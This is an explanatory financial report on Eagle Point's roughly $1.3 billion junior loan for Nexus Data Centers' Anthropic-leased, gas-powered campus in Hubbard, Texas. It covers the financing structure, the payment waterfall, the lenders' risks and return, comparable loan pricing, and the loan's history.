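# Eagle Point's $1.3 billion loan for an Anthropic data center in Hubbard, Texas

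## What was lent, to whom and for what?

On August 19, 2026, the American investment manager Eagle Point Credit Management announced that it had led a loan of about $1.3 billion to a subsidiary of Nexus Data Centers, a Texas developer. Nexus is building a data center campus outside Hubbard, a city about 70 miles south of Dallas, powered by a gas-fired plant on the site. The loan is the riskier part of a financing of roughly $16 billion, most of which comes from a group of banks led by Morgan Stanley. Anthropic, the AI company behind the Claude models, will be the main tenant, and Google has promised to cover some of Anthropic's rent and power payments if Anthropic defaults.

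Eagle Point confirmed the loan and its purpose, but the amounts, the tenant's name and Google's role come from press reports that rely on unnamed people.

### The parties

Eagle Point, based in Greenwich, Connecticut, manages about $14 billion for institutions and individual investors. Thomas Majewski founded it in 2012 with the investment firm Stone Point Capital. It works in private credit, which consists of loans that investment funds make and hold themselves, outside the banks and the public bond markets. A private borrower negotiates with one fund or a handful of them, and nobody has to publish the contract, which is one reason so little about this loan is public.

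Nexus Data Centers, the borrower's parent, is a young company based in The Woodlands, near Houston, and Hubbard is its first campus. Nexus said in a December 2025 statement, *Nexus Partners With Transition Equity Partners to Advance Buildout*, that its founders had a combined record of more than $155 billion in construction projects. That record must come almost entirely from their earlier careers, since Nexus has begun only one campus. The statement also announced an investment of undisclosed size by Transition Equity Partners, a private equity firm that specializes in energy infrastructure. Nexus's selling point is behind-the-meter power, which is electricity that a site generates for itself without waiting for a connection to the public grid.

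Anthropic develops AI models and sells access to them. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 for its initial public offering, describes the company as a public benefit corporation. Delaware law requires such a company to weigh its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, which for Anthropic is the responsible development of advanced AI.

Google has the most complicated position. It was already a large investor in Anthropic, the tenant. Quartz (2026) reported that Google bought about 10% of the company for $300 million in 2023 and agreed in April to invest up to $40 billion. Google and the chipmaker Broadcom also design the processors that Anthropic plans to install at Hubbard. In return for its guarantee, Google expects to receive about 20% of the data center and power project, according to a July 30 *Wall Street Journal* report that Reuters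 summarized and CNA carried. That would make Google a part owner of Anthropic's landlord.

Morgan Stanley leads the banks. The cover of Anthropic's share prospectus also lists it among the firms due to sell the stock.

### Why an AI company rents

So far, Anthropic has mostly chosen not to build and own its data centers. According to its prospectus, it spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by June 30 it had signed leases worth about $321.4 billion that had not yet begun (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*).

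Anthropic says its customers want more computing than it can supply, and it admits that it has underestimated its needs in the past. Its plan, according to the prospectus, is "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments" (accelerators are the specialized chips that train and run AI models). Data centers take a long time to build. The first building at Hubbard is scheduled to take 21 months, from January 2026 to October 2027, according to w.media's *Eagle Point loan greenlights first phase of Nexus’ hyperscale campus* (2026). A company that signs for the building first can choose the chips later, when it knows more about what is available and what it can afford.

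A second motive is to depend less on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which have sold Anthropic much of its computing but also compete with it. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, relaying *Fortune*'s reading of the prospectus, described a plan to reduce that dependence, in which outside partners supply the property, the power and the day-to-day operation, and Anthropic leases the capacity. Hubbard fits the plan only in part. Nexus does not compete with Anthropic, but Google does, and the project ties Anthropic to Google again through Google's guarantee, chips and expected share.

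The developer can borrow because the tenant has signed a lease. Nexus has no other finished campus whose rent could repay $16 billion, so its lenders must rely on the rent from this one. Clifford Chance's July briefing *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026) sorts data center bonds by who backs the lease. If a hyperscaler (a very large cloud company such as Google or Amazon) signs the lease or guarantees an unrated tenant's payments, the lease can carry an investment-grade rating, though weaknesses in the deal's structure may still lower the bond's own rating. Where that support is capped or missing, the rating depends on the project's own prospects.

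The arrangement moves the construction risk away from the tenant. A smaller Anthropic lease in Nova Scotia illustrates this. The developer, EverWind Fuels, will build and own a 95-megawatt data center and lease it to Anthropic for 20 years. Its vice-president Laurel Munroe told reporters that "the risk sits with EverWind and our lenders, not Nova Scotians", according to CityNews' *Anthropic needs rapid growth to keep up spending* (2026). She was reassuring local taxpayers, but lenders to such a project do accept that risk. Anthropic still pays for this protection, most likely through its rent, because a developer has to recover its interest costs.

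The $16 billion pays for the buildings and a power plant at Hubbard. The chips, which are likely to be the most expensive thing on the site, are a separate purchase with separate lenders, and Anthropic has arranged for Broadcom to finance them. Epoch AI, a research group, traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind an earlier set of Anthropic sites that the company Fluidstack leases, with about $35 billion going toward chips and about $15.2 billion toward buildings.

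### How the $16 billion adds up

Bankers call this kind of lending project finance. The lenders rely on one project's income for repayment and take that project's assets as security, with no claim on anything else the sponsor owns. This requires putting the project in its own company. Nexus registered one of the Hubbard buildings with the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation under the name Nexus Data Centers Hubbard LLC, and answered "No" when the form asked whether the tenant was providing the funds. Once such a building is earning rent, lenders often restrict the developer's access to the money. White & Case's *High yield bond markets ride the data center boom* describes "lockbox" accounts, in which an independent trustee receives the tenant's payments and sets aside what the debt requires before the developer gets anything.

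Senior debt has the first claim on a project's income and assets. Mezzanine debt ranks behind senior debt and ahead of only the owners, so it usually carries a higher interest rate. A HoldCo loan goes to a holding company that owns the project company and can repay the loan only from what the project company can pay it.

Bloomberg called the $1.3 billion loan mezzanine debt, according to *Eagle Point lends $1.3bn for an Anthropic data center* (Dina, 2026), while Eagle Point called it a HoldCo loan. Both terms can apply, because "mezzanine" describes the loan's place in the order of repayment and "HoldCo" describes which company owes the money. "Junior loan" covers both. Eagle Point identified the borrower only as a subsidiary of Nexus. Its earlier loans went to Nexus Apex Holdings, which may or may not be the borrower this time.

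Bank financing makes up the larger part of the package. The *Journal*'s July report, in CNA's version, put it at $15 billion, consisting of a $14 billion bridge loan and a revolving credit facility. A bridge loan is short-term debt that the borrower plans to replace with longer-term debt. A source in Octus' *Anthropic-Linked Nexus Data Centers Lining Up Roughly $15B in Bridge Financing* expected bonds or other loans to replace this one in the fall. A revolving facility lets the borrower draw money, repay it and draw again up to a limit.

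| Part of the package | Amount | Lenders | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge loan | $14 billion | Banks led by Morgan Stanley | *Wall Street Journal*, via CNA |
| Revolving credit facility | About $1 billion | The same banks | Subtraction: $15 billion less $14 billion |
| Junior loan | About $1.3 billion | Eagle Point and other investors | Bloomberg, via Dina |
| Total | About $16.3 billion | | Bloomberg's figure is roughly $16 billion |

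The junior loan is about 8% of the total. The revolving facility's size is a shaky inference because the other numbers are so round, and Octus described the entire $15 billion as a bridge loan. A revolving facility only limits how much Nexus can borrow, so Nexus may borrow somewhat less than the total.

All the amounts in the table are debt. The owners' money would be in addition to that, and its amount is not public. We can't estimate it from Google's reported 20% stake, because Google is to receive that stake in exchange for its guarantee rather than cash.

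It is also slightly unclear what the money will pay for. Dina wrote that Nexus will use it to finish a 2,900-acre campus, while Eagle Point described the first of several phases. Eagle Point's version is more believable. The package the *Journal* described includes a 1.6-gigawatt power plant, but Octus cited a March report of plans for as much as 7.7 gigawatts eventually. A 7.7-gigawatt campus would cost far more than $16 billion.

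Eagle Point did not publish the junior loan's interest rate or repayment date. The closest public figure is the rate on one of its earlier, senior loans to Nexus. According to Octus, a securities filing showed that at the end of 2025 this loan paid 11 percentage points above SOFR, the benchmark American rate for overnight borrowing. That was high for senior debt, but the project had far less of its funding in place then, so the junior loan's rate can't be inferred from it.

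### What Eagle Point announced, and what Bloomberg reported

In its announcement, Eagle Point called itself the lead investor and said its money had helped complete the capital structure, the project's combined debt and equity, for the first phase. This allowed Nexus to reach a final investment decision, the point at which a project's backers commit to building it because the financing is in place. At Hubbard, this was more a financial milestone than a physical one, since Nexus had said publicly in December 2025 that construction was already under way. Eagle Point's earlier loans had helped fund the development to that stage.

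Eagle Point did not give the loan amount in its announcement or name Anthropic, Google or any of the banks. The closest it came to identifying a tenant was when Jennifer Powers, its head of infrastructure credit, mentioned computing for "leading hyperscalers and large language models in the AI space". Eagle Point also said it was skilled at arranging deals with "robust downside protection", but outsiders cannot check whether this loan has such protection because nobody has published the contract.

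Bloomberg reported the rest on the same day. According to Dina, a person familiar with the project told Bloomberg about the $16 billion package and Anthropic's role as primary tenant, and Bloomberg put the junior loan at about $1.3 billion. w.media attributes the $1.3 billion figure to Bloomberg's "sources".

Anthropic's tenancy looks well supported. The *Journal* had reported it three weeks earlier from its own sources, including the number of leases (four), and Octus had also described the campus as leased to Anthropic. Both also reported the bank financing of about $15 billion. The $1.3 billion figure has less support. It fits the gap between $15 billion and $16 billion, but those figures are so round that almost any loan between $1 billion and $1.5 billion would fit too.

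It is also unclear whether the $15 billion bank loan has closed. The banks were still in advanced talks in late July, and neither Nexus nor Morgan Stanley seems to have announced a closing since. The best evidence that the money is committed is indirect. Eagle Point called the first phase's capital structure complete, which it would hardly have done if the bank loan were missing.

The companies have provided little further detail. When reporters asked about the bank talks in July, Anthropic and Nexus declined to comment, and Google and Morgan Stanley did not respond, according to Quartz. Octus got no reply from Nexus or Transition Equity Partners.

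Eagle Point is the largest single investor in a loan of about $1.3 billion, according to Bloomberg's report as relayed by Dina. Dina's title is less careful and has Eagle Point lending the full amount. There are other lenders, whose names are not public, so Eagle Point's own share must be smaller. It would be more than half with one other lender, but with two, Eagle Point could be the largest investor with a little over $433 million. The full $1.3 billion would have equaled about 9% of the assets the firm manages, a large share to lend for one developer's first campus.

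## How does the junior loan rank, and what could its lenders lose?

The junior loan ranks behind about $15 billion of bank-led senior debt, according to The Next Web's *A $1.3bn loan will help build a Texas data centre for Anthropic* (2026), and ahead of only the owners. This order matters mainly if Anthropic's rent comes late or falls short, or if the lenders have to sell the campus to recover their money.

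The Hubbard loan agreements are not public. Their terms probably resemble the fairly standard pattern that law firms working on data center financings have described for similar loans, but they could differ on any point.

### One month's rent

If the campus is finished, Anthropic pays its monthly rent to the project company, the Nexus subsidiary that owns the buildings. The money goes into a lockbox account and is paid out in a fixed order, which bankers call a waterfall.

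The project company first pays its running costs: gas for the power plant, maintenance, staff, insurance and taxes. The banks let suppliers go ahead of them because a campus that can't buy gas earns no rent, which would leave the banks with nothing. Next, the company pays the interest on the senior debt, then any senior principal due that month. After that it tops up its reserves, which usually hold money for big repairs and several months of debt payments.

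Whatever is left can go to the project company's owner, the holding company that owes the junior loan, only if the project passes the senior lenders' tests. The holding company then pays the interest on the junior loan. It may also have to use the rest to repay principal early, before the owners take anything. *Hyperscaler Data Centers* (Messina, Moniri and colleagues, 2025) lists this kind of "cash flow sweep" among the usual protections for lenders to holding companies.

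The table below shows two imaginary months. The loan sizes come from the press reports, but the rent and costs are made up, and the interest rates (6.5% a year on $15 billion of senior debt and 12% on the junior loan) are assumptions.

| Millions of dollars | Full rent | Rent 10% short |
|---|---|---|
| Rent from Anthropic | 160 | 144 |
| Running costs | 20 | 20 |
| **Left for senior debt** | **140** | **124** |
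| Senior interest | 81 | 81 |
| Senior principal | 29 | 29 |
| Reserves | 5 | 5 |
| **Left over** | **25** | **9** |
| Goes up to the holding company | 25 | 0 |
| Junior interest due | 13 | 13 |

In the good month, the holding company receives $25 million, pays $13 million of interest and has $12 million left for principal. If it received that much every month, it would need a little over six years to repay the loan, so the junior lenders are probably counting on a refinancing or a sale to return most of their money. In the bad month, the junior lenders receive nothing, although the banks still receive everything they are due.

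The $29 million of senior principal payments fits long-term debt better than the current bridge loan, which probably has little or no principal to repay on a schedule because Nexus plans to replace it. The order of payment would be much the same under either loan.

Google is expected to own 20% of the project, but it isn't public at which level. If Google holds shares in the project company itself, it would normally receive a fifth of every distribution, so only $20 million of the $25 million would reach the holding company. If its stake is higher up the ownership chain, the junior lenders would be paid before Google.

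### The test that stops the cash

In the bad month $9 million was left over, yet none of it went up. The reason is a test that lenders usually base on the debt service coverage ratio, which compares what a project earns with what it owes its lenders over the same period:

*Debt service coverage ratio = (income − running costs and taxes) ÷ (interest + scheduled principal)*

With full rent, the ratio in the example is 140 ÷ 110, so the project earns about $1.27 for every dollar it has to pay the banks. With rent 10% short, the ratio falls to 124 ÷ 110, or about 1.13. If the loan agreement requires at least 1.20 (another assumption), the project fails the test and the money left over stays in a blocked account, which is called a distribution lock-up. Lenders normally run the test over a longer period, often the past twelve months, so one month of short rent wouldn't cause a lock-up, but a year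 of it would.

According to White & Case's *Debt markets evolve as data center boom builds*, data center loans now combine elements of project finance, which typically includes continuing financial tests, and real estate lending, which often includes cash sweeps.

The lock-up makes the junior loan much more sensitive to a shortfall than the senior debt is. In the example, the ratio drops below 1.20 once rent falls by more than 5%, and the junior lenders then get nothing. The project can still pay the banks in full until rent has fallen by about 19%.

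Under a long lease at a fixed rent, a shortfall is more likely to come from a late building or a tenant that stops paying than from a gradual 5% drop in rent. Anthropic has reportedly signed four leases. If they were equal in size and one building wasn't ready, a quarter of the rent would be missing, and even the banks wouldn't be paid in full in this example.

The project company can usually release the locked-up money once it passes the test again. If it keeps failing, senior lenders often have the right to use the money to pay down the senior debt. Meanwhile, the holding company has no money to pay the interest on its own loan, which is still due unless the loan lets it postpone payment.

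A developer with several campuses can reduce this problem, but Nexus has only Hubbard. ArentFox Schiff's *An Introduction to US Data Center Financing Structures for AI Infrastructure Development* describes HoldCo loans secured on several projects at once, so that one project's income can make up for a shortfall at another.

### Two companies, two sets of creditors

A HoldCo lender ranks behind the project company's creditors even if it signs no agreement to do so. Its borrower's main asset is shares in the project company, and shareholders collect only after the company's creditors have been paid. Lawyers call this structural subordination. A lender can also rank behind another by contract, when both lend to the same company and one agrees to wait.

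The junior loan ranks behind the project company's other creditors as well as the banks. Suppose the project company failed while owing $200 million to its builder and $50 million to its gas supplier. The junior lenders would have no claim on the project company, so the builder and the supplier would have to be paid before any value reached the shares. If Nexus needed another $1 billion to cover an overrun and the project company borrowed it, that debt would also rank ahead of the junior loan.

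HoldCo lenders therefore try to make up for their low rank with contract terms. ArentFox Schiff's guide mentions approval rights over important changes to project agreements, regular reporting and limits on "leakage", meaning money leaving the companies that back the loan. Messina and colleagues also mention financial covenants tied to the performance of the construction loan below the holding company. These would give the junior lenders a warning, and perhaps a right to act, before the holding company missed a payment.

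The Hubbard lease is the agreement the junior lenders most need to protect. If Nexus could, without their approval, cut Anthropic's rent or make it easier for Anthropic to terminate the lease, it could damage the junior loan without changing the loan agreement. Eagle Point has not disclosed whether it has approval rights over the lease.

### What the shares are worth as security

According to Messina and colleagues, HoldCo loans are typically secured by a pledge of the parent's shares in the project, with no direct claim on the project's own assets. At Hubbard, that would mean the banks have the buildings and the power plant as security, while Eagle Point and its fellow lenders have the shares in the company that owns them.

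If the holding company defaults, the junior lenders can seize the shares or sell them. Seizing them would give the lenders control of the company that holds the land, the permits, the building contracts and the Anthropic lease. They could then replace the managers, finish construction or look for a buyer.

But the junior lenders would take over the company along with its debts. If it owed the banks $15 billion, it would still owe them $15 billion after the takeover, and the shares would be worth only whatever the project is worth above that amount. The pledge's weakness is that the junior lenders are most likely to need the shares when the project is in trouble, which is when the shares are likely to be worth least.

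Junior lenders who took control of a half-built campus might also have to pay to finish it, and if they refused, they could lose everything they had already put in. They would also need the banks' cooperation, because senior loan agreements often treat a change of owner as a default. Lenders of $1.3 billion would normally settle this with the banks before lending.

### Interest before there is any rent

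The first building at Hubbard is scheduled to be finished in October 2027, more than a year after the junior loan closed. Until then the campus earns no rent from it, so the holding company needs another way to pay interest. It can borrow extra at the start and set that money aside, or the lenders can agree to add unpaid interest to the principal, known as payment in kind. Payment in kind is common for junior loans during construction, but nobody has said whether the Hubbard loan uses it.

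If it does, the $1.3 billion debt, at 12% a year, grows to about $1.46 billion after one year and $1.63 billion after two. Junior interest would then take up about $16 million of the $25 million in the imaginary good month, and repaying the loan from rent alone would take nearly nine years.

Postponing interest also leaves more of the lenders' money at risk. A lender paid 12% a year in cash has recovered nearly a quarter of its money after two years, even if the borrower then fails, while one that lets the interest build up has recovered nothing. Its claim on the campus is larger, but that doesn't make the campus more valuable.

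Moody's warned in *Power without delivery* that a completed AI data center doesn't necessarily generate cash, and that the delay between finishing construction and being ready to operate may be a growing risk for lenders. It added that such delays may matter little for eventual repayment when a tenant with an investment-grade rating has signed a long lease. At Hubbard, that reassurance depends partly on Google's guarantee.

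### How an 8% fall in value could wipe out the loan

The table shows how the proceeds would be divided if the project failed and the lenders sold it, assuming that Nexus had drawn all $15 billion of senior debt and owed $1.3 billion on the junior loan. This illustration leaves out legal costs, unpaid supplier bills and accumulated interest.

| What the project is worth | Banks receive | Junior lenders receive | Owners receive |
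|---|---|---|---|
| $18 billion | $15 billion | $1.3 billion | $1.7 billion |
| $16.3 billion | $15 billion | $1.3 billion | Nothing |
| $15.65 billion | $15 billion | $0.65 billion | Nothing |
| $15 billion | $15 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
| $12 billion | $12 billion | Nothing | Nothing |

Repaying all the lenders would take $16.3 billion. If they recovered 4% less, or $15.65 billion, the junior lenders would lose half their money. If they recovered 8% less, or $15 billion, the junior lenders would lose all of it and the banks would lose nothing.

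The junior loan is small compared with the very large loan that ranks ahead of it, so only a narrow range of sale prices would leave its lenders with a partial loss. Selling a large, specialized campus in a hurry could easily move the price by 8%. If the junior lenders lose anything, they could well lose most of their money.

The junior lenders are safer than the second row suggests because the owners' equity takes the first losses. The amount of equity at Hubbard is undisclosed, but Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana offers a rough guide. It raised more than $27 billion of debt and roughly $2.5 billion of equity, according to ArentFox Schiff, so equity was about 8% of the total. With the same proportion, Hubbard would have about $1.5 billion of equity and a total value of $17.8 billion. That value would have to fall by about 8% before the junior lenders lost anything, and by about 16% before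 they lost everything.

ArentFox Schiff also says that debt is often 65% to 70% of the property's value in data center securitizations, which are bonds repaid from the rent on finished buildings. If Hubbard's total debt were 70% of the campus's value, that value could fall by 30% before the junior lenders lost anything. The 8% figure is therefore the worst case, in which there is no equity. But in the 70% case, a fall of about 36% would wipe out the junior loan, only six points beyond where its losses begin.

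Equity here should also mean the value of the owners' stake, which can differ from the cash they put in. A campus with a signed tenant may be worth more than it cost to build, and an unfinished one may be worth far less. If the campus would sell for $18 billion when finished but still needs $2.5 billion of work, a buyer would pay about $15.5 billion today, and the junior lenders would get back $500 million, or 38 cents on the dollar.

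A delay can shrink the cushion even if the price doesn't fall. At 6.5%, interest on $15 billion is $975 million a year. Construction budgets normally include interest until the planned opening date. If the campus opened a year later than budgeted and the project company borrowed to pay the banks that year's interest, the debt ahead of the junior loan would rise by three-quarters of the junior loan's size.

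### What return would make up for the risk?

Junior lenders accept all this because they charge more. How much more they need depends on how likely they think a default is.

Take the rates from the earlier example, and treat the senior debt as perfectly safe. A hundred dollars of senior debt grows to $106.50 in a year. A hundred dollars of junior debt grows to $112 if the borrower survives and to nothing if it defaults. Writing *p* for the chance of default in a year, the two are equally good on average when:

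*(1 − p) × 1.12 = 1.065*

This gives *p* = 1 − 1.065 ÷ 1.12, or about 4.9% a year. The extra interest leaves the junior lenders ahead of the banks on average only if the risk is lower than that.

A yearly default risk of 4.9% adds up to about 14% over three years. That break-even assumes the junior lenders lose everything in a default. If they could expect to recover half their principal, they could tolerate a default risk of about 8.9% a year. But the junior slice is thin enough that a modest shortfall could wipe it out, which is a reason to stay closer to 4.9%.

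The extra 5.5 percentage points on $1.3 billion come to $71.5 million a year, so a total loss would cancel about 18 years of that extra income. A fund with many such loans to unrelated borrowers can hope that the extra interest on the good loans covers the losses on the bad ones. A lender with one big loan to one campus can't offset a loss this way, and would reasonably want more than the break-even rate.

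The calculation is also crude because the risk probably varies from year to year. It should be highest during construction and when the bridge loan comes due, and much lower once the buildings are full and long-term debt is in place.

For Nexus, though, junior debt can be worth its high rate. At the assumed rates, the junior loan raises the average cost of borrowing the $16.3 billion from 6.5% to only about 6.9%, and the owners don't have to find another $1.3 billion themselves. Banks may not have been willing to lend that last $1.3 billion at any reasonable price. White & Case reported that project finance lenders have reached their maximum exposure to the leading data center developers, so borrowers are turning to private credit and mezzanine debt. Nexus is too new to be one of those developers, but it needs money from the same banks.

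### What similar loans have cost

The 12% is an assumption that is hard to check because private credit contracts are rarely public. There seems to be no published price from 2025 or 2026 for a comparable junior loan, meaning one to the holding company of a single data center project.

Prices for safer or different kinds of debt are easier to find. Octus found the rate on Nexus's earlier loan in a securities filing. The other prices in the table come from ArentFox Schiff's guide, New Project Media's *Private credit is gaining traction in financing powered assets for data centers* and The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026). CoreWeave rents out computing on AI chips, and EdgeConneX builds and runs data centers.

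| Debt | Date | Percentage points over the benchmark | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Hyperion notes, rated A+ | October 2025 | About 2.25 over US Treasuries | ArentFox Schiff |
| EdgeConneX bank loan | Not given | 2.5 over SOFR | New Project Media |
| CoreWeave, $8.5 billion, investment grade | March 2026 | 2.25 over SOFR | The Energy Mag |
| CoreWeave, $3.1 billion | May 2026 | 4.5 | The Energy Mag |
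| CoreWeave, $2.6 billion, rated Ba2 | August 2026 | 5.5 | The Energy Mag |
| Earlier senior loan to Nexus | End of 2025 | 11 over SOFR | Octus |

CoreWeave's August loan is a useful comparison mainly because it closed in the same month that Eagle Point announced the Hubbard loan. CoreWeave first offered 4.25 to 4.5 points over the benchmark but ended up paying 5.5. The March loan was priced at 2.25 points, but it had stronger contracts behind it, so the market doesn't account for the whole difference. Still, the Hubbard lenders were settling their terms when investors were asking more for risky AI debt.

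Investors have since asked for higher returns. Some of CoreWeave's bonds yielded roughly 15% to 16% in October, according to KSL's *Private credit roundup*, a Reuters report. In the same report, James Martin, a credit strategist at the bank SMBC, said investors preferred data center projects closer to completion and were "demanding more compensation" for the others. In August, Hubbard's first building was still more than a year from its planned completion.

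General estimates of the cost of private credit are lower. White & Case puts it at about 1.5 to 2 percentage points above what banks charge for construction debt. New Project Media gives a common range of 1.5 to 3 points over SOFR, or more, depending on the tenant, the security and how certain the power supply is. Much of the data center private credit these estimates cover has the first claim on its project, so a junior loan should cost more.

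If SOFR is 4%, CoreWeave's August loan would cost about 9.5% a year before fees and discounts, and the earlier Nexus loan about 15%. The new Hubbard loan's rate could plausibly fall between the two. The loan ranks lower than the earlier Nexus loan did, but the project now has a tenant and nearly all its funding. With senior debt still at 6.5%, junior lenders earning 9.5% would break even at a default risk of 2.7% a year, and those earning 15% would break even at 7.4%. So 12% is a reasonable guess for the new loan's rate, but the range around it is wide.

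The junior loan's lenders could earn far more than 12% a year if the loan guarantees them a minimum return and is refinanced early. Such a guarantee protects lenders from losing most of their interest when a borrower refinances quickly. Eagle Point's listed fund, Eagle Point Credit Company, had one on an earlier Nexus investment, according to MarketBeat's *What Eagle Point Credit (ECC) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*. The fund had put in $72 million, and at the end of June it valued the investment at $94 million because it expected Nexus to repay early and owe the guaranteed minimum.

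The same fund may already have disclosed the interest rate on the Hubbard loan. MarketBeat reported that a new senior secured loan and equity positions appeared in the fund's September schedule of investments after a refinancing on July 30. That entry could be the fund's piece of the junior loan despite the "senior secured" label, because a loan can rank first among the holding company's debts and still rank behind everything the project company owes. If it is, the schedule should show the loan's interest rate and repayment date, and the equity positions would also give the fund a share of any profit above the interest.

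## How did a $150 million land loan grow to $1.3 billion, and whose money is it?

Around September 2025, Eagle Point began working on a senior loan of about $150 million to Nexus, secured by the land at Hubbard, according to The Next Web. Over the following months, the two companies enlarged the loan and changed its structure several times, ending with the $1.3 billion junior loan. 金融界's *Anthropic关联数据中心获13亿美元私募信贷贷款，AI基建融资再添巨型交易* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's report more fully, attributes this history to one unnamed person, but the account is consistent with Eagle Point's public statements.

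### Four loans in under a year

In March 2026 Eagle Point announced that it had made the second of two senior secured loans to Nexus Apex Holdings, which Nexus owns. Jennifer Powers of Eagle Point called both loans "nine-figure", so they must total at least $200 million. Octus found the first loan's interest rate in a securities filing dated the end of 2025, so that loan was in place by then.

These loans probably came before Nexus had a tenant. In March Eagle Point still called the campus "proposed", and it described the kinds of companies the site would suit but didn't say that any had signed a lease. It later said that its work with Nexus had begun at the "pre-NTP" stage, before Nexus gave its builder the formal order to start work, called a notice to proceed.

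When Eagle Point announced the junior loan in August, Nexus's chief executive, Ivan Van der Walt, counted four financings from the firm. If the junior loan was the fourth, Eagle Point made another loan, probably between March and August, that it doesn't seem to have announced.

According to The Next Web, the final deal was easier to arrange because Anthropic won a competitive process to become the main tenant and Google agreed to guarantee the senior debt. The competition is mildly reassuring for the lenders, because it suggests that other companies wanted the site and that one of them might replace Anthropic. But Anthropic is most likely to stop paying when demand for AI computing is weak, and the other bidders might not want the site then either.

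### What changed for Eagle Point

| | Land loan, as first planned | Junior loan |
|---|---|---|
| Size | About $150 million | About $1.3 billion |
| Debt ranking ahead of it | Probably none | About $15 billion |
| Likely security | The Hubbard land | Shares in the project company |
| Main tenant | None announced | Anthropic |
| Money to build the first phase | Not yet raised | In place, according to Eagle Point |

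The land was weaker security than it sounds. If the loan covered the whole 2,900-acre campus, $150 million came to about $52,000 an acre, many times what Texas ranch land usually sells for. To recover their money by selling the land, the lenders would have needed a buyer who also wanted to build a data center or power plant there.

Nexus may have pledged its gas engines too. In March Eagle Point called the two loans "asset-backed" and said its equipment finance team had helped assess them. Engines would be useful security for a project that might never be built, because a lender can remove and resell them. The banks probably now have the first claim on both the land and the engines.

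Eagle Point therefore moved to a loan that is less likely to default, but its lenders would probably recover much less if it did. For example, if the land loan had a 20% chance of default and its lenders would have recovered 60 cents on the dollar, their expected loss was 8% of the loan (0.20 × 0.40). If the junior loan has a 6% chance of default and its lenders would recover nothing, their expected loss is 6%. Under these assumptions, the junior loan is safer per dollar even though it ranks lower.

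These probabilities are invented, and a 12% default risk on the junior loan would reverse the answer. The loss in a default doesn't depend on them. In this example, it would have been $60 million for the land loan's lenders and would be $1.3 billion on the junior loan.

### Did the new money repay the earlier loans?

It repaid at least some of them. Eagle Point Credit Company, the firm's listed fund, had invested in Nexus Apex Holdings, and its chief financial officer, Ken Onorio, told investors that the July 30 refinancing had replaced that deal, according to MarketBeat.

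Banks lending $15 billion against a campus would normally insist on the first claim on its land, which Eagle Point's earlier senior loans probably already had. Nexus had to repay those loans, or persuade Eagle Point to give up its first claim, before the banks could have it.

The source of the money that repaid Eagle Point isn't public. The *Journal* reported on the same day, July 30, that the banks were still in advanced talks. The money could have come from the banks, the junior loan or the financing that Eagle Point never announced. If it came from the junior loan, part of the $1.3 billion went to earlier lenders instead of construction. Repaying $200 million would have used about 15% of the loan, not counting any minimum return.

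That minimum return was expensive for Nexus. The fund valued its $72 million investment at $94 million, or $1.31 for each dollar. At the earlier loan's rate of about 15%, $72 million would earn about $11 million a year. The $22 million gain equaled about two years of that interest, though the deal was at most about ten months old.

This was an excellent result for the fund, but the money came from new lenders, not from rent. The early lenders' main risk was that Nexus would be unable to raise more money, and the result is evidence that it could. It is weaker evidence that the junior loan will be repaid, because that depends on the campus opening and earning rent, or at least seeming likely enough to do so that another lender will refinance the loan. Thomas Majewski, who runs both the fund and Eagle Point, warned investors that such gains may not come every quarter.

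### A corporate-loan investor moves into infrastructure

Eagle Point is best known for investing in collateralized loan obligations, or CLOs. A CLO buys a large pool of loans to companies and pays for them by issuing securities in layers. The top layers are paid first from the money the loans bring in, and the bottom layer, called the equity, gets whatever is left. Eagle Point Credit Company mainly buys CLO equity, so the firm has long experience with investments that are paid last.

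In the Hubbard deal, Eagle Point is again among the last to be paid, but this time it depends on a single borrower. A CLO typically holds loans to a hundred or more companies, so a few of them can fail without wiping out the equity.

Weaker returns on CLO equity give the firm a reason to look beyond CLOs. Majewski said the returns have suffered because interest margins on corporate loans have shrunk faster than the CLOs' own borrowing costs, according to MarketBeat. Infrastructure loans and the fund's other newer kinds of investment made up about 38% of its portfolio at the end of September, up from 16% a year earlier. The fund's rules generally cap investments outside CLOs at 50%, though Majewski said the fund could seek to change them.

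The fund's record outside CLOs looks good so far. Since 2020 it has put more than $800 million into such investments, with a return of about 18% a year before the fund's expenses. The nearly $350 million that it has fully cashed in earned about 28% a year. The investments it still holds must therefore have returned less than 18% a year, at the values Eagle Point currently gives them. Quick, profitable repayments like the one from Nexus raise the average for cashed-in investments, while slow or troubled loans remain among those the fund still holds.

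Eagle Point (2026) said that it launched its infrastructure lending strategy in 2025, mainly to make senior secured loans to mid-sized businesses and projects connected with the energy transition. It led eight deals in the first year, in areas such as battery storage, recycling and data centers. The Hubbard loan, by contrast, is a junior loan to a $16 billion campus that runs on gas.

### How concentrated is the position?

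The loan would be 9% of Eagle Point's assets only if the firm held all of it, but other investors hold part. Half the loan would be a little under 5% of the firm's assets, and a third would be about 3%.

Those percentages probably understate the size of the position for the clients who own it. Nearly $6 billion of the $14 billion the firm manages is in a separate strategy called Portfolio Debt Securities, according to Eagle Point's review. If none of that money went into Hubbard, the whole loan would equal about 16% of the rest. The loan also equals more than 40% of the $3 billion Eagle Point raised from investors in 2025, a record year for new clients.

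If the loan failed, Eagle Point would lose fees and reputation, but its clients would bear most of the direct losses. Each client's loss would depend on how much of the loan the client's fund or account held.

### Whose money is it?

According to its regulatory brochure, Eagle Point manages money for private funds, separate accounts for institutions and wealthy individuals, and registered funds, some of which the public can buy on the stock exchange. The firm may be able to divide one loan among many of them. According to a notice from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American investment funds, five of Eagle Point's registered funds applied for permission to invest alongside one another and affiliated funds. They included Eagle Point Credit Company and Eagle Point Income Company, both listed in New York.

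Eagle Point Credit Company is the fund with a confirmed Nexus investment. Its per-share figures imply that it has about 130 million shares and that its ordinary shareholders had roughly $600 million in net assets at the end of June. The $94 million Nexus investment was therefore about 16% of those net assets, far above the 9% ceiling for the whole firm.

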